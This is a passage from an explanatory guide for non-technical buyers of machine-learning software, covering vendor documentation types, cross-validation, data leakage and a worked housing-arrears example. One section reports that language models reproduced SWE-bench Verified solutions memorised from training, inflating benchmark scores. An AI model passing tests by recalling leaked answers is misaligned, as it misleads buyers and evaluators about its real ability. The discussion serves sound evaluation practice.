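# Documentation of machine-learning software for buyers without technical training

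## Who buys AI software, and which documents the vendor supplies

Documentation of machine-learning software is the written information that a vendor gives to people outside the company about a system's purpose, data, methods, test results and limits. Machine-learning software derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Documentation matters most to organisations that use such software without having built it, such as a city sorting permit applications, a hospital looking for patients likely to deteriorate, a school trying to identify pupils who may drop out, or a firm screening job applicants. The vendor is the company that sells or licenses the system, and the buyer is the organisation that purchases it and is responsible for its use. EU law calls the vendor the "provider" and the buyer the "deployer". Under the definitions in *Article 3*, a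 page of the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, a company that sells a system under its own name counts as the provider even if another firm developed it.

Governments buy most of their AI from private vendors, according to Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Five of the seven US cities interviewed for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) had no capacity to develop AI themselves. Seven is a small sample, but Kuehnert and colleagues expect dependence on vendors to be hardest on local governments with the fewest resources. Institutions also acquire some AI without anyone deciding to buy it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on software that warns colleges about struggling students, lists subscriptions, philanthropic donations and cheap purchases that escape review among the ways AI features enter systems an institution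 already has.

The vendor and the buyer then each know things that the other does not. In the college case, the vendor knows which facts about students the software uses, what data it learned from and what it aims to predict. The college knows its students, how many advisers it employs and what it owes to disadvantaged groups. *Fairness Theatre* blames the contract, which keeps each side's knowledge from informing the other's decisions. Vendors also invoke trade secrecy. Kuehnert and colleagues cite Brauneis and Goodman's earlier analysis of records requests to 42 US agencies, which consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as the training data or the inputs behind a decision. Public servants are still legally and ethically responsible for decisions that the software shapes.

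Economists use the term "market for lemons", after the American word for a bad used car, for a market in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers do not. In theory, if buyers can verify quality and disclosure costs nothing, good sellers disclose, and buyers can infer that sellers who don't are bad. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, point out that this often fails in practice because sellers have reason to publicise good news, hide bad news and add complexity that obscures both.

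They also ran an experiment in which participants worked through three kinds of task, ten rounds in all. In each round, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, and others saw an accuracy score. A further group, in a market with many bad systems, saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of the data. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid bad systems, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems on offer. It helped less once bad systems dominated. Participants who saw both scores also avoided the bad systems, but they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over everything. A little relevant information can therefore help a lot,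 but more of it does not guarantee a better decision. However, the participants were individuals rather than purchasing departments, and they got the scores from the experimenters, whereas a real buyer gets them from the seller.

### What the buyer is buying

In this invented example, a county housing office has 4,000 tenants, and 160 of them (4%) fall behind on their rent over six months. The office wants to reach these tenants while a phone call or a payment plan can still help, so it is considering software that predicts who will fall behind. The vendor built the software using records of 10,000 tenants, 2,000 from each of five cities. Of those 10,000 tenants, 1,000 (10%) fell behind.

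The core of the product is a model, a calculation with many adjustable numbers. It takes facts about a tenant, such as how long the tenancy has lasted or how many payments came late last year, and produces a result. During training, a program works through past tenants whose outcomes the vendor already knows and looks for the numbers that bring the model's results closest to those outcomes. The vendor can then run the trained model on new tenants.

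Nobody in this process writes down a rule such as "two late payments mean trouble", so documentation of machine learning has to cover more than an ordinary software manual. A buyer can check payroll software against the tax rules it should follow, but a trained model has no such rulebook, so the evidence has to come from tests and from knowledge of the examples the model learned from. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) warns that a system from one country or field may do badly in another, and that such systems tend to fail silently, appearing to work normally on data quite unlike what they learned from. The housing office would get a list with some wrong names on it and no error message.

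Training data are the records used to build the model. A model can do very well on these just by fitting their quirks, as a pupil can do well on last year's exam by memorising the answers. To estimate how well the model will do on new tenants, the vendor has to hold some records back during training, called test data, and then try the model on them.

The term "validation" is confusing because it has two meanings. Developers often divide their records into three parts, which *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) lists as training, validation (also called development) and testing. In that scheme, the validation data serve mainly for tuning. The vendor might try twenty versions of the arrears model, compare them on the validation data and keep the best. In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, validation data likewise serve to evaluate the trained system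 and tune its settings, while testing data provide an independent evaluation before the system goes on sale. In ordinary speech and much sales material, "validated" means something closer to "proven to work".

When a vendor tests twenty versions of a model on the same records and picks the best, that version wins partly because it happened to suit those records, and its score is probably higher than it would be on new ones. The vendor can still truthfully write "validated on 2,000 tenants" if it used their records only for tuning. The broad sense of "validation" is more useful to a buyer. It means testing a model on cases that played no part in its training, to estimate how well it will do on new ones. Even then, the housing office should ask whether the vendor also used those cases to choose between versions.

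The arrears model gives each tenant a score, for example from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater risk. A score of 70 may mean only that the tenant ranks above one with a score of 60, not that the chance of arrears is 70%. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software flags a tenant for a call from a housing officer. A lower threshold flags more of the tenants who will fall behind, but also more who would have paid anyway. The vendor may well have set a default, but the right threshold depends on how many calls the office's staff can make and how much harm a needless call does there.

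The catch rate, which technical documents call sensitivity or recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags. If the software flagged 80 of the 160 tenants who went on to miss their rent, its catch rate would be 50%. Chmielinski and colleagues give cancer detection as a use where this figure should probably come first, because missing a case does so much harm. The catch rate alone is easy to inflate, since software that flagged all 4,000 tenants would have a catch rate of 100% and be useless.

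The base rate is the share of true cases in a whole population, regardless of what the software predicts. Here, the true cases are tenants in arrears, who make up 10% of the vendor's training data but 4% of the county tenants on whom the model would be used. The office cannot see this difference from the software itself, so it has to find the vendor's figure in a document and compare it with its own.

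### The documents and where they came from

The document a vendor supplies could be one of several with similar names. Vendors do not always use these names consistently, so it helps to ask who wrote a document and for whom.

| Document | Written by | Main reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales material | The vendor | Possible customers | To win the sale |
| Model card | The model's developer | Other developers, in principle anyone | To state one model's intended use, test results and limits |
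| Datasheet | Whoever assembled the dataset | People deciding whether to use the data | To record where data came from and what they suit |
| IBM-style FactSheet | The supplier of an AI service | Developers building on the service | To declare how the finished service performed in the supplier's tests |
| GovAI FactSheet | The vendor | Public agencies | To answer a buyer's standard questions |
| System card | The company behind the system | Experts and the public | To show how models and other parts work together |
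| Instructions for use | The vendor | The buyer's staff | To explain the system's purpose and proper use |
| Technical file | The vendor | Regulators | To show how the system meets legal requirements |
| Audit report | An outside examiner | Whoever commissioned it, sometimes the public | To check the vendor's claims |

The datasheet takes its name from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Gebru and colleagues wanted the same for machine-learning datasets, and the 2018 proposals for model cards and FactSheets both cited their idea. Gebru and colleagues wrote for dataset creators and users, and hoped that filling in the sheet would make creators think harder about their work. They also made clear that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. This limit is important for buyers because the sheet is the creator's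 own description, and someone would still have to look at the data to confirm it.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, a group mostly at Google, proposed the companion document for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding partly to a series of failures that came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. A model card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which cover topics such as basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. It includes places for the decision threshold and for uses that the developer advises against. Mitchell and colleagues did not insist on details of the training data, accepting that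 a company might not be able to provide them.

IBM's version, proposed in *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), is modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document common in telecommunications and transport in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests, whereas certification and audit reports rely on testing by someone outside the company. Arnold and colleagues recognised that a supplier free to choose its own measures and test conditions may choose flattering ones. They proposed standardising the tests so precisely that customers could repeat them, which might make outside testing unnecessary. Customers would still need staff and data to repeat the tests, and the housing office may have neither.

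Arnold and colleagues also insisted on describing the finished service, because a service may combine many models and can be unsafe even if each one is safe. A similar concern led to the system card. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, noted that software for ranking posts passes data through several models, ordinary code and sometimes human reviewers, so a card for any one model leaves out most of the process. The paper proposed an overview diagram with links to the separate model cards and a worked example that the reader could alter. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the first system card, for the ranking of Instagram's feed.

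The same gap would affect the housing office. Its product would include a feed from the rent ledger, a screen for the officers and a default threshold as well as the model. If the ledger feed ran two weeks late, the software would flag tenants who had already paid, even though the model card was still accurate. System cards have not reliably filled this gap. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most of them concentrate on the underlying model and omit subjects such as access controls, security updates and logging. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) provide templates for datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work because they consider practice there less mature. A buyer purchases a whole system, so it most needs system documentation, which is the least developed kind.

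Instructions for use and the technical file come from product law more than from computer science. The AI Act defines instructions for use as the information the provider gives the deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use. The technical file goes to government authorities. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency, describes the categories of information the file must contain for high-risk systems. Sales material also has some legal standing, because the Act includes the provider's promotional statements in a system's intended purpose. A brochure saying that the software will predict arrears therefore helps define what the product is for, though it is poor evidence that the product works.

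An audit report can be the strongest document a vendor supplies, if it covers what the buyer needs to know. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies relied on outside security and management certificates, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO standards, as a sign that a vendor is well run. No comparable certificates existed for a model's behaviour, its bias or its suitability for a particular setting. A SOC 2 report could reassure the housing office about how the vendor stores tenants' records, but it would not show whether the model's predictions are good.

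### Written for developers, read by purchasers

Few of these documents were originally designed for purchasing officers. Arnold and colleagues wrote that consumers of AI services "tend to be developers", and they were concerned with the gap in expertise between data scientists and other programmers. Mitchell and colleagues listed a wider range of readers for model cards, including policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system and people whom a model affects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, its evaluation measures and the computing power it requires. Roughly 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how a person might understand the model's workings. These priorities suit an engineer choosing a component,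 but a housing manager would care more about uses to avoid and interpretability than about architecture or computing power.

The cards also vary widely. NTIA compared several from 2023 and found that Meta gave the percentage of training data from each source for its first LLaMA language model, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix of publicly available material. A reader cannot tell whether a company left out such details for business reasons or because of something about the system. Many office products are built on general models like these, so the vendor may itself be relying on another company's card.

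One remedy, recommended by Chmielinski and colleagues, is to write separate versions for different readers. A data scientist may need performance measures, while a compliance officer may need the licence and the origin of the data. Rewording technical explanations for each reader carries a risk, since Meta conceded that adding or deleting a single word can make an explanation wrong. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less complete than those for customers or regulators, particularly where trade secrets or personal information are involved. The housing office can therefore reasonably ask for more than it finds on the vendor's website.

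Some documents start with the buyer. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, adapted model cards and IBM's FactSheet into a form with 23 open questions for agencies to put to vendors. According to Kuehnert and colleagues, more than 300 public organisations have used the form, though that figure doesn't measure how well vendors fill it in. The *Trustworthy AI Procurement Card*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a similar card that a buyer can demand during a purchase, use to compare products or versions, and build on for its own tests. The catalogue entry had no examples of its use.

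### What oversight requires

The usual argument for this documentation is that it lets the buyer oversee the system. "Oversight" can mean anything from a signature on a form to a person watching a screen, so it needs a testable definition. A buyer has oversight if it can use evidence to choose, test, monitor, correct and stop a system.

For the housing office, choosing means comparing the product with its rivals and with having no software, and being able to turn it down. Testing means running the software on the county's past tenants, whose outcomes the office knows, before any officer relies on it. Monitoring means tracking whom the software flags and who actually falls behind once it is in use, and noticing if the flags become less accurate. Correcting can range from moving the threshold or fixing a wrong entry in the rent ledger to making the vendor retrain the model. Stopping means switching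 the software off, which requires a contract that permits it and a way of working without the software.

Documents support some of these abilities more than others. Amironesei and Dunietz write that documentation can convey, among other things, test results, suitable uses and, where available, performance after release, all of which help buyers choose, test and monitor software. Chmielinski and colleagues write that an organisation might give human reviewers more of the decisions, or take the system offline, when documents are missing or misleading or reveal a fault. A document can give a buyer a reason to correct or stop a system in these ways, but it does not by itself give the buyer the power to do so. Chmielinski and colleagues call documentation "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability.

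Documentation also differs from an output explanation, which is information about a single result. Procope and colleagues draw on a distinction in the research literature between global explanations, which describe how a whole system works, and local ones, which explain a particular prediction. If the software flags a tenant and shows "three late payments since March" beside her name, that is a local explanation. It may help the officer start the conversation, or notice that the ledger is wrong and she paid on time. It doesn't show how often flagged tenants actually fall into arrears. The office needs test results from many tenants for that, though those results don't explain why the software flagged this one.

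## Cross-validation and what a vendor's test result shows

Suppose the arrears vendor's documentation gives a catch rate of 80% and adds that the figure is cross-validated. The housing office can't judge that figure until it knows how the vendor divided its 10,000 tenants between training and testing. Two vendors with the same records, and even the same model, can honestly report very different figures if they split the records differently.

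### Ways of splitting the records

The simplest procedure is a single held-out test. The vendor sets aside 2,000 tenants at random, trains the model on the other 8,000 and then runs it on the 2,000. About 200 of those should have fallen behind, since 10% of the vendor's tenants did, and if the model flags 160 of them, the catch rate is 80%. This test takes little computing and is easy to explain, but 200 cases is a small sample. Even if the model's true catch rate were exactly 80%, the result would be off by about three points in a typical draw, and by more than five points in roughly one draw out of twenty, depending on which tenants landed in the test set.

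Cross-validation uses every record for testing once. In K-fold cross-validation, the vendor divides the records at random into K equal parts, called folds, where K is usually 5 or 10. It trains a model on all the folds but one, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats this until every fold has had its turn. With 10,000 tenants and K = 5, the vendor trains five models on 8,000 tenants each and tests each model on the remaining 2,000. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write the result as an average error:

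Err(CV) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n, where eᵢ = ℓ( f(xᵢ, θ₋ₖ), yᵢ )

The number of records is n (10,000), i is any one tenant, and k is the fold that contains that tenant. The facts known about the tenant are xᵢ, and what happened is yᵢ. The symbol θ₋ₖ stands for the model's adjustable numbers after training on every fold except k, so f(xᵢ, θ₋ₖ) is the prediction of a model that was not trained on this tenant's record. The loss function ℓ scores the error in that prediction, and eᵢ is the score for one tenant. In the simplest version, the score is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so Err(CV) is the share of wrong predictions. For a catch rate, the vendor looks only at the tenants who fell behind and averages the share that the models flagged.

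When a vendor uses ordinary cross-validation to compare twenty versions on the same folds, luck still inflates the best version's score. Nested cross-validation deals with this by using different data to choose the version and to test it. The vendor sets aside one fold, runs a smaller cross-validation within the other four to compare the twenty versions, retrains the best one on all four, and tests it once on the fold set aside. It then repeats the process for each of the other folds. This takes 405 rounds of training instead of 100, so vendors have a reason to skip it. Bates and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which produces better error bars, so a buyer who reads "nested cross-validation" should check that the vendor used it to choose between versions.

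All of these procedures can use random folds, which treat each record as unrelated to the others. A vendor can instead split by group, keeping related records, such as those of one person, household or city, in the same fold. It can also split by time, training on earlier records and testing on later ones, which matches how a buyer will use the software.

| Procedure | How the vendor splits the records | What the result estimates |
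|---|---|---|
| Single held-out test | One random part for testing | Performance on more tenants from the same places, from one draw |
| K-fold cross-validation | Each random part in turn | The same, using every record |
| Nested cross-validation | Versions compared inside the training folds only | The same, with the choice of version included |
| Split by group | All records of a person or city together | Performance on new people or in new cities |
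| Split by time | Earlier records for training, later ones for testing | Performance in the next period |

A vendor can combine these, for example by leaving out one city at a time and choosing between versions only within the other four.

### Why 0.80 and 0.64 can both be correct

The arrears vendor runs five-fold cross-validation twice on the same 10,000 tenants, first with random folds and then with each of its five cities as one fold.

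| Split | Catch rate in each fold | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Five random folds | 0.82, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.80 |
| One city left out at a time | 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.70, 0.58 | 0.64 |

The vendor's arithmetic is correct and its reporting is honest. With random folds, the training data includes about 1,600 tenants from each test tenant's own city. The model can therefore pick up patterns peculiar to that city, such as a local benefit that always arrives late in January or a landlord who records part payments as missed ones. These patterns are real and help the model make predictions for other tenants in the same city, but they are useless or misleading elsewhere. When the vendor leaves a whole city out of the training data, only patterns which that city shares with the others can help the model.

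So 0.80 is a fair estimate for more tenants from the five cities, and 0.64 for a city where the vendor has no data. The county is not one of the five cities, so the housing office is much closer to the second situation. If one of the five cities were buying the software, 0.80 would be the better guide, although a score from a split by time would be better still. Hospitals have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite research in which models trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did not carry over to another's, because of subtle differences in how hospitals produce the images.

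In the county, where 160 tenants fall behind, the software would find 128 of them at a catch rate of 80% and about 102 at 64%. In a place like the worst of the five cities, where the rate was 52%, it would find about 83. The result for each fold is therefore useful as well as the mean. If each fold contains 200 true cases, chance would spread the results by about three points either way, and the random folds vary by no more than that. The cities vary far more, so the model does work better in some places than in others. Five cities are a small sample, and the county's rate could be lower than 52%, especially if the county is rural and the cities are not. The office would need external validation or a test on its own records to find out.

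### The model that the office actually gets

Even with the right split, the reported figure usually comes from models that the vendor doesn't sell. Five-fold cross-validation produces five models, each trained on four-fifths of the records. The vendor usually discards them and trains a sixth on all 10,000 tenants, because more data generally helps. The housing office buys this sixth model, which nobody has tested because no tenants were left over to test it on.

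Cross-validation can be a better guide to how well a vendor's training method works on average than to the error of the particular model a buyer gets. Suppose a hundred vendors each collect data on 10,000 tenants from the same population and train a model in the same way. Their models will differ slightly because their tenants differ, and some will be more accurate than others. Bates and colleagues proved that, for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares (a standard method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of facts), cross-validation comes closer to the average error across all the possible vendors than to the error of the one model the buyer is buying.

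Suppose a second dataset contains the same facts about tenants as the vendor's, but chance has given the tenants different outcomes. Under the assumptions of the proof, cross-validation on the second dataset would be just as good a guide to the vendor's model as cross-validation on the vendor's own data. The same is true of a single held-out test if the vendor then retrains the model on all the data.

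The proof covers only linear regression, though earlier researchers had noticed that cross-validation tracks the error of a particular model only weakly. The difference between Err and Err_XY is negligible when there are many records for each fact that the model uses. With 10,000 tenants and perhaps twenty facts about each, the difference is probably too small to matter to the housing office, but it could matter for a medical product built from a hundred patients with thousands of measurements each.

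Retraining on all the data is normal practice, and Bates and colleagues see no practical concern in the small extra uncertainty it adds after a single split. An ordinary mistake in the last step is a more likely problem. The vendor might load the wrong file, or keep a threshold that suited the earlier models when the new model's scores are higher. None of the five test results would reveal such a mistake. To guard against it, a vendor can hold back a final group of tenants from the start, though this leaves fewer to train on. The buyer can also run the delivered model on its own past cases.

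The vendor's error bars are also too narrow. The vendor might write that the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 81%. The usual calculation for the five random folds gets the margin of one percentage point by dividing the spread of the five results by the square root of five and multiplying by 1.96. Dividing by the square root of five narrows the interval, which is justified only if the results are independent. They aren't, because any two of the five models share 6,000 of their 8,000 training tenants, and every tenant is used for testing in one round and for training in the other four.

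Bates and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 90 records and 1,000 facts about each, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the truth 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to meet that 10% target. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, looked for the same problem in about 1,800 real and benchmark datasets. The 95% intervals contained the result from a separate, held-out half of the data only 55% of the time. Part of that shortfall probably arises because the held-out result also varies by chance. Still, leaving out the division by the square root raised the figure to about 87%.

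With that correction, the interval is 0.77 to 0.83 for the random folds and 0.46 to 0.82 for the cities. An interval around 0.80 only allows for chance differences among tenants in the five cities, so the county could not use it to anticipate a score of 0.64, even if it were calculated perfectly.

### How test results come out too high

Everything so far assumes that the vendor kept the test records properly separate from training. If the vendor didn't, there is data leakage: the model gets information during training that it wouldn't have in real use, and the test result looks better than it should.

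Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields to see how common leakage is in research. Together the reviews had found errors in 294 papers, and every review had found leakage. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with errors in 648 papers. One review of legal prediction on that list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers, while a medical review found them in 3 of 15. The list is not a systematic sample, partly because each field has its own words for the same mistakes, and Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound.

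The survey covered academic papers, so it is only indirect evidence about commercial software. Vendors might be more careful than academics, because a product that disappoints loses customers, or less careful, because outsiders rarely get to read their code. But trained researchers who expect expert review often make these mistakes, and a buyer has no obvious reason to assume that vendors don't.

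Kapoor and Narayanan sort the mistakes into eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set, preparing both sets together, using both sets to choose the model's inputs, and leaving duplicates in the data. A fifth is giving the model facts it should not have. In the other three, the test records don't match the cases the claim is about, because of their order in time, their relation to training records, or biased sampling. This is a broad use of the word "leakage", and it would cover a vendor that quoted 0.80 to the county, since the test tenants come from five cities and the claim is about tenants elsewhere.

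Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war to see how much difference leakage makes. Among the twelve papers with complete published code and data, they found errors only in the four that claimed complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers. In the fourth, it fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure called AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case where the event happened above a random case where it didn't (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). All four papers appeared in leading journals of political science and international relations.

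Later work has tried to measure which mistakes matter most. One way is to compare published papers. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review of medical models, found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of leakage, but the papers may have differed in other ways too. Controlled experiments are more convincing because the researcher introduces one mistake on purpose and changes nothing else. Roth ran such experiments on 2,047 datasets. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, used eight datasets, with three kinds of model and 600 paired comparisons.

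Choosing the best version of a model on the same folds used to test it tends to inflate its score. Suppose the vendor's twenty versions all have a true catch rate of 0.80. On a test set with 200 true cases, the best of them would score about 0.85 on average by luck alone, if their errors were unrelated. Real versions tend to miss the same tenants, which makes the effect smaller. Roth found that picking the best of ten versions on the test data raised AUC by an average of 0.040 compared with picking one at random, and raised it in 92% of datasets. Some of that gain is real, because some versions are better than others, and Roth attributes the gain that remains in very large datasets to these differences.

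**The same person in two folds.** If the vendor keeps one record per tenant for every half-year, a tenant with four records may have three in the training data and one in the test data. The model can then score well by matching her to her own earlier records, which it couldn't do for a new tenant. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same mistake with patients in a study of tissue samples. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a paper on drones that respond to human gestures, notes that the mistake often goes unnoticed because its main symptom is unusually high accuracy. Sharma tested an extreme version by copying a fifth of the test records into the training data. AUC rose by 0.015 on average, and by 0.026 for random forests, a type of model that can memorise individual records fairly easily. Buyers can ask whether the vendor split the data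 by person, which prevents the mistake by keeping all of a tenant's records on the same side of the split.

Before training a model, developers usually fill in missing values, put figures on a common scale and decide which facts to use. If they do this before setting aside the test records, those records influence the result. Textbooks warn against this, but the damage seems to depend on whether the step uses outcomes. In Sharma's experiments, rescaling all the data together or filling gaps with a typical value made practically no difference. Choosing inputs by how closely they tracked the outcome added 1.9 points, and replacing a category with its average outcome added 2.4.

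A housing vendor might be tempted to use that last technique, replacing each street name with the share of its tenants who fell behind. On a street with two tenants, each tenant's own outcome would then make up half of the figure the model uses to predict it. Sharma found false gains of 5.9 points with about two records per category and 0.6 points with fifty. The categories were meaningless by design, so none of the gain could be real. Roth found a similar pattern in a much larger set of data, with almost no effect from preparation that ignores outcomes. This reassurance is limited because Sharma tested only one simple way of filling gaps, and filling gaps in training and test data together was one of the errors behind the civil-war results.

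**Information from the future.** Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for it. The arrears vendor could do the same by accident. If the rent ledger has a field for "payment plan agreed", and staff fill it in only after a tenant falls behind, the model will predict arrears very well on old records and badly on current ones. No form of cross-validation is sure to expose this, because every fold contains the field. Housing officers know how the records came about, so they may be better placed to check for this problem than the vendor's engineers, provided they get a list of the facts the model uses and when each one becomes available.

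Random folds also ignore time, so the model can learn from later tenants to predict outcomes for earlier ones. In 14 datasets with real dates, Roth found that ignoring the order of events raised AUC by 0.023 on average. Fourteen datasets is a small sample, and the effect will depend on how fast conditions change. A rise in rents or a change in benefits between the training period and the purchase could make it much larger.

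**Small samples.** The number of true cases matters more than the number of records. One of the civil-war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan calculated an uncertainty range of 0.66 to 0.95 for that result. Nine of the 12 papers had compared models without calculating uncertainty. Small samples also make other mistakes worse. In Roth's data, choosing the best version on the test set raised AUC by 0.115 with 50 records and by 0.048 with 1,000. A vendor with data on 10,000 tenants can still have this problem in its results for particular groups. If only 20 tenants over 75 fell behind, each one changes that group's catch rate by five percentage points.

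### Products built on language models

Buyers of chatbots and writing assistants will seldom find cross-validation in the documentation. These products use large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of documents. Five-fold cross-validation would require five extra rounds of a training process that is extremely expensive to run once. Vendors have often licensed the model from another company and can't retrain it. Even the model's developer would struggle to divide a large part of the internet into folds, because copies and paraphrases of the same page would end up in different folds.

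Developers use benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, and anyone with access to a model can run it. It works like a single held-out test, as long as the tasks weren't in the training data. If the tasks or their solutions are on the internet, the model may have learned from them. This form of leakage is called contamination.

The clearest recent case involves SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. A model is given a project's code and a description of a problem, it changes the code, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark, which it had released in 2024. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the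 tasks. All three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. The Google model gave details of one task and its solution when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI compared this to students seeing the questions and answers before an exam. It also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

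The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flaws in the tasks that nobody examined. Because contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, a buyer has no simple way to correct the published figure.

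The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. When Epoch AI runs the test, it cuts off internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the human solution. But these precautions can't remove any solutions a model learned in training.

Moving to a newer benchmark has not solved the problem. OpenAI recommended one called SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but five months later it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the tasks there were broken as well. A good score also may not mean that the work is usable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain three of the 12 projects to review AI-written repairs, and found that they would have rejected many that passed the automatic tests.

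Ganhotra (2026) writes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies use these numbers to decide which tools to buy. He proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail, with checks for leakage and a second score on a cleaned-up set of tasks. Some of this information is starting to appear. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has begun to publish reviews of benchmark quality, which a buyer can consult before giving weight to a vendor's score.

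Suppose the housing office is also considering a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about rent. A public benchmark score for the underlying model would be weak evidence even without contamination, because the benchmark contains nothing about the county's rules. The vendor could get better evidence by testing the chatbot on a private set of tenants' questions written after the model's training ended, but it would have to keep those questions from the staff who write the chatbot's instructions. If the staff adjust the instructions until the chatbot gets the test questions right, they are tuning and testing on the same data, as with the twenty versions of the arrears model.

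### What the vendor should write

A useful statement on validation can be short. For a predictive product such as the arrears model, the vendor should give:

- the unit it split by (record, person, household, city or period), and the method;
- which choices it made using which data, including the inputs, the version and the threshold;
- the result for each fold, with the number of true cases in it;
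- whether it retrained the delivered model afterwards, and whether anyone has tested that model;
- one paragraph that a reader without training can follow.

Kapoor and Narayanan have a longer version for researchers, called a model info sheet. In answering its 21 questions, researchers must explain why the test data are properly separate, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases match the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan drew it up because existing model cards didn't deal with leakage. They tried it on the four faulty civil-war papers and found that it would have exposed every error, none of which readers could have found from the papers alone. They admit that an author can fill in the sheet wrongly, that this may give false reassurance, and that nobody can confirm the answers without the code and data. Even so, a precise claim is easier to challenge than a vague one. If a vendor writes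 that it kept each tenant's records in one fold and this is untrue, the buyer can point to a specific false statement.

For the arrears software, the plain-language paragraph might read:

> We built this model from the records of 10,000 tenants in five cities, one record per tenant. Of those tenants, 1,000 fell behind on their rent within six months. To estimate how the model might work in a new place, we trained it on four cities and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each city. We chose the settings and the threshold without using the test city. On average, the model flagged 64% of the tenants who fell behind, with a range from 52% in the worst city to 74% in the best. When we mixed the cities together, it flagged 80%, but you can expect that figure only if you are one of the five cities. We then trained the version you will receive on all five cities, and we have not tested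 it on new tenants. We have no results from rural areas or from later years. We recommend trying the model on your own past records before you rely on it. We report separately how many tenants it flags who would have paid.

From this, a housing manager can see that the county is more like the 64% case than the 80% one, that the worst result is a real possibility, and that her office still has to run its own test.

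Virginia's *AI Vendor Assessment Plan*, a form that state agencies complete when they buy AI, has a row for "Validation methodology". The row has one yes/no box for whether the vendor provided it, another for whether it is adequate for the state's use, and a space for notes. The form doesn't define "adequate". An official with no background in machine learning could easily tick "yes" in both boxes for a vendor that wrote "five-fold cross-validation, catch rate 0.80".

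Other parts of the form are better. They include a table for performance figures, with results for subgroups, and the agency has to record whether it tested the system itself, had independent validation or is "relying on vendor claims", so it must disclose when it has no evidence of its own. But an official could complete every line on validation and performance without learning that the vendor had put records from the same city in both the training and test data. It would help to add a question about which groups of records, such as those from one city, the vendor kept together when it split the data, and another about the lowest result for any one part.

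## Documentation of training data, and whether results hold for the buyer

A test result describes the cases in the test, whereas the housing office wants to know about its own 4,000 tenants. To get from one to the other, it has to accept several premises:

- The model did well on the vendor's data.
- The buyer's cases resemble those data.
- The recorded outcome means the same thing in both places.
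- Little has changed since the period that the data cover.
- Therefore, the model will do well for the buyer.

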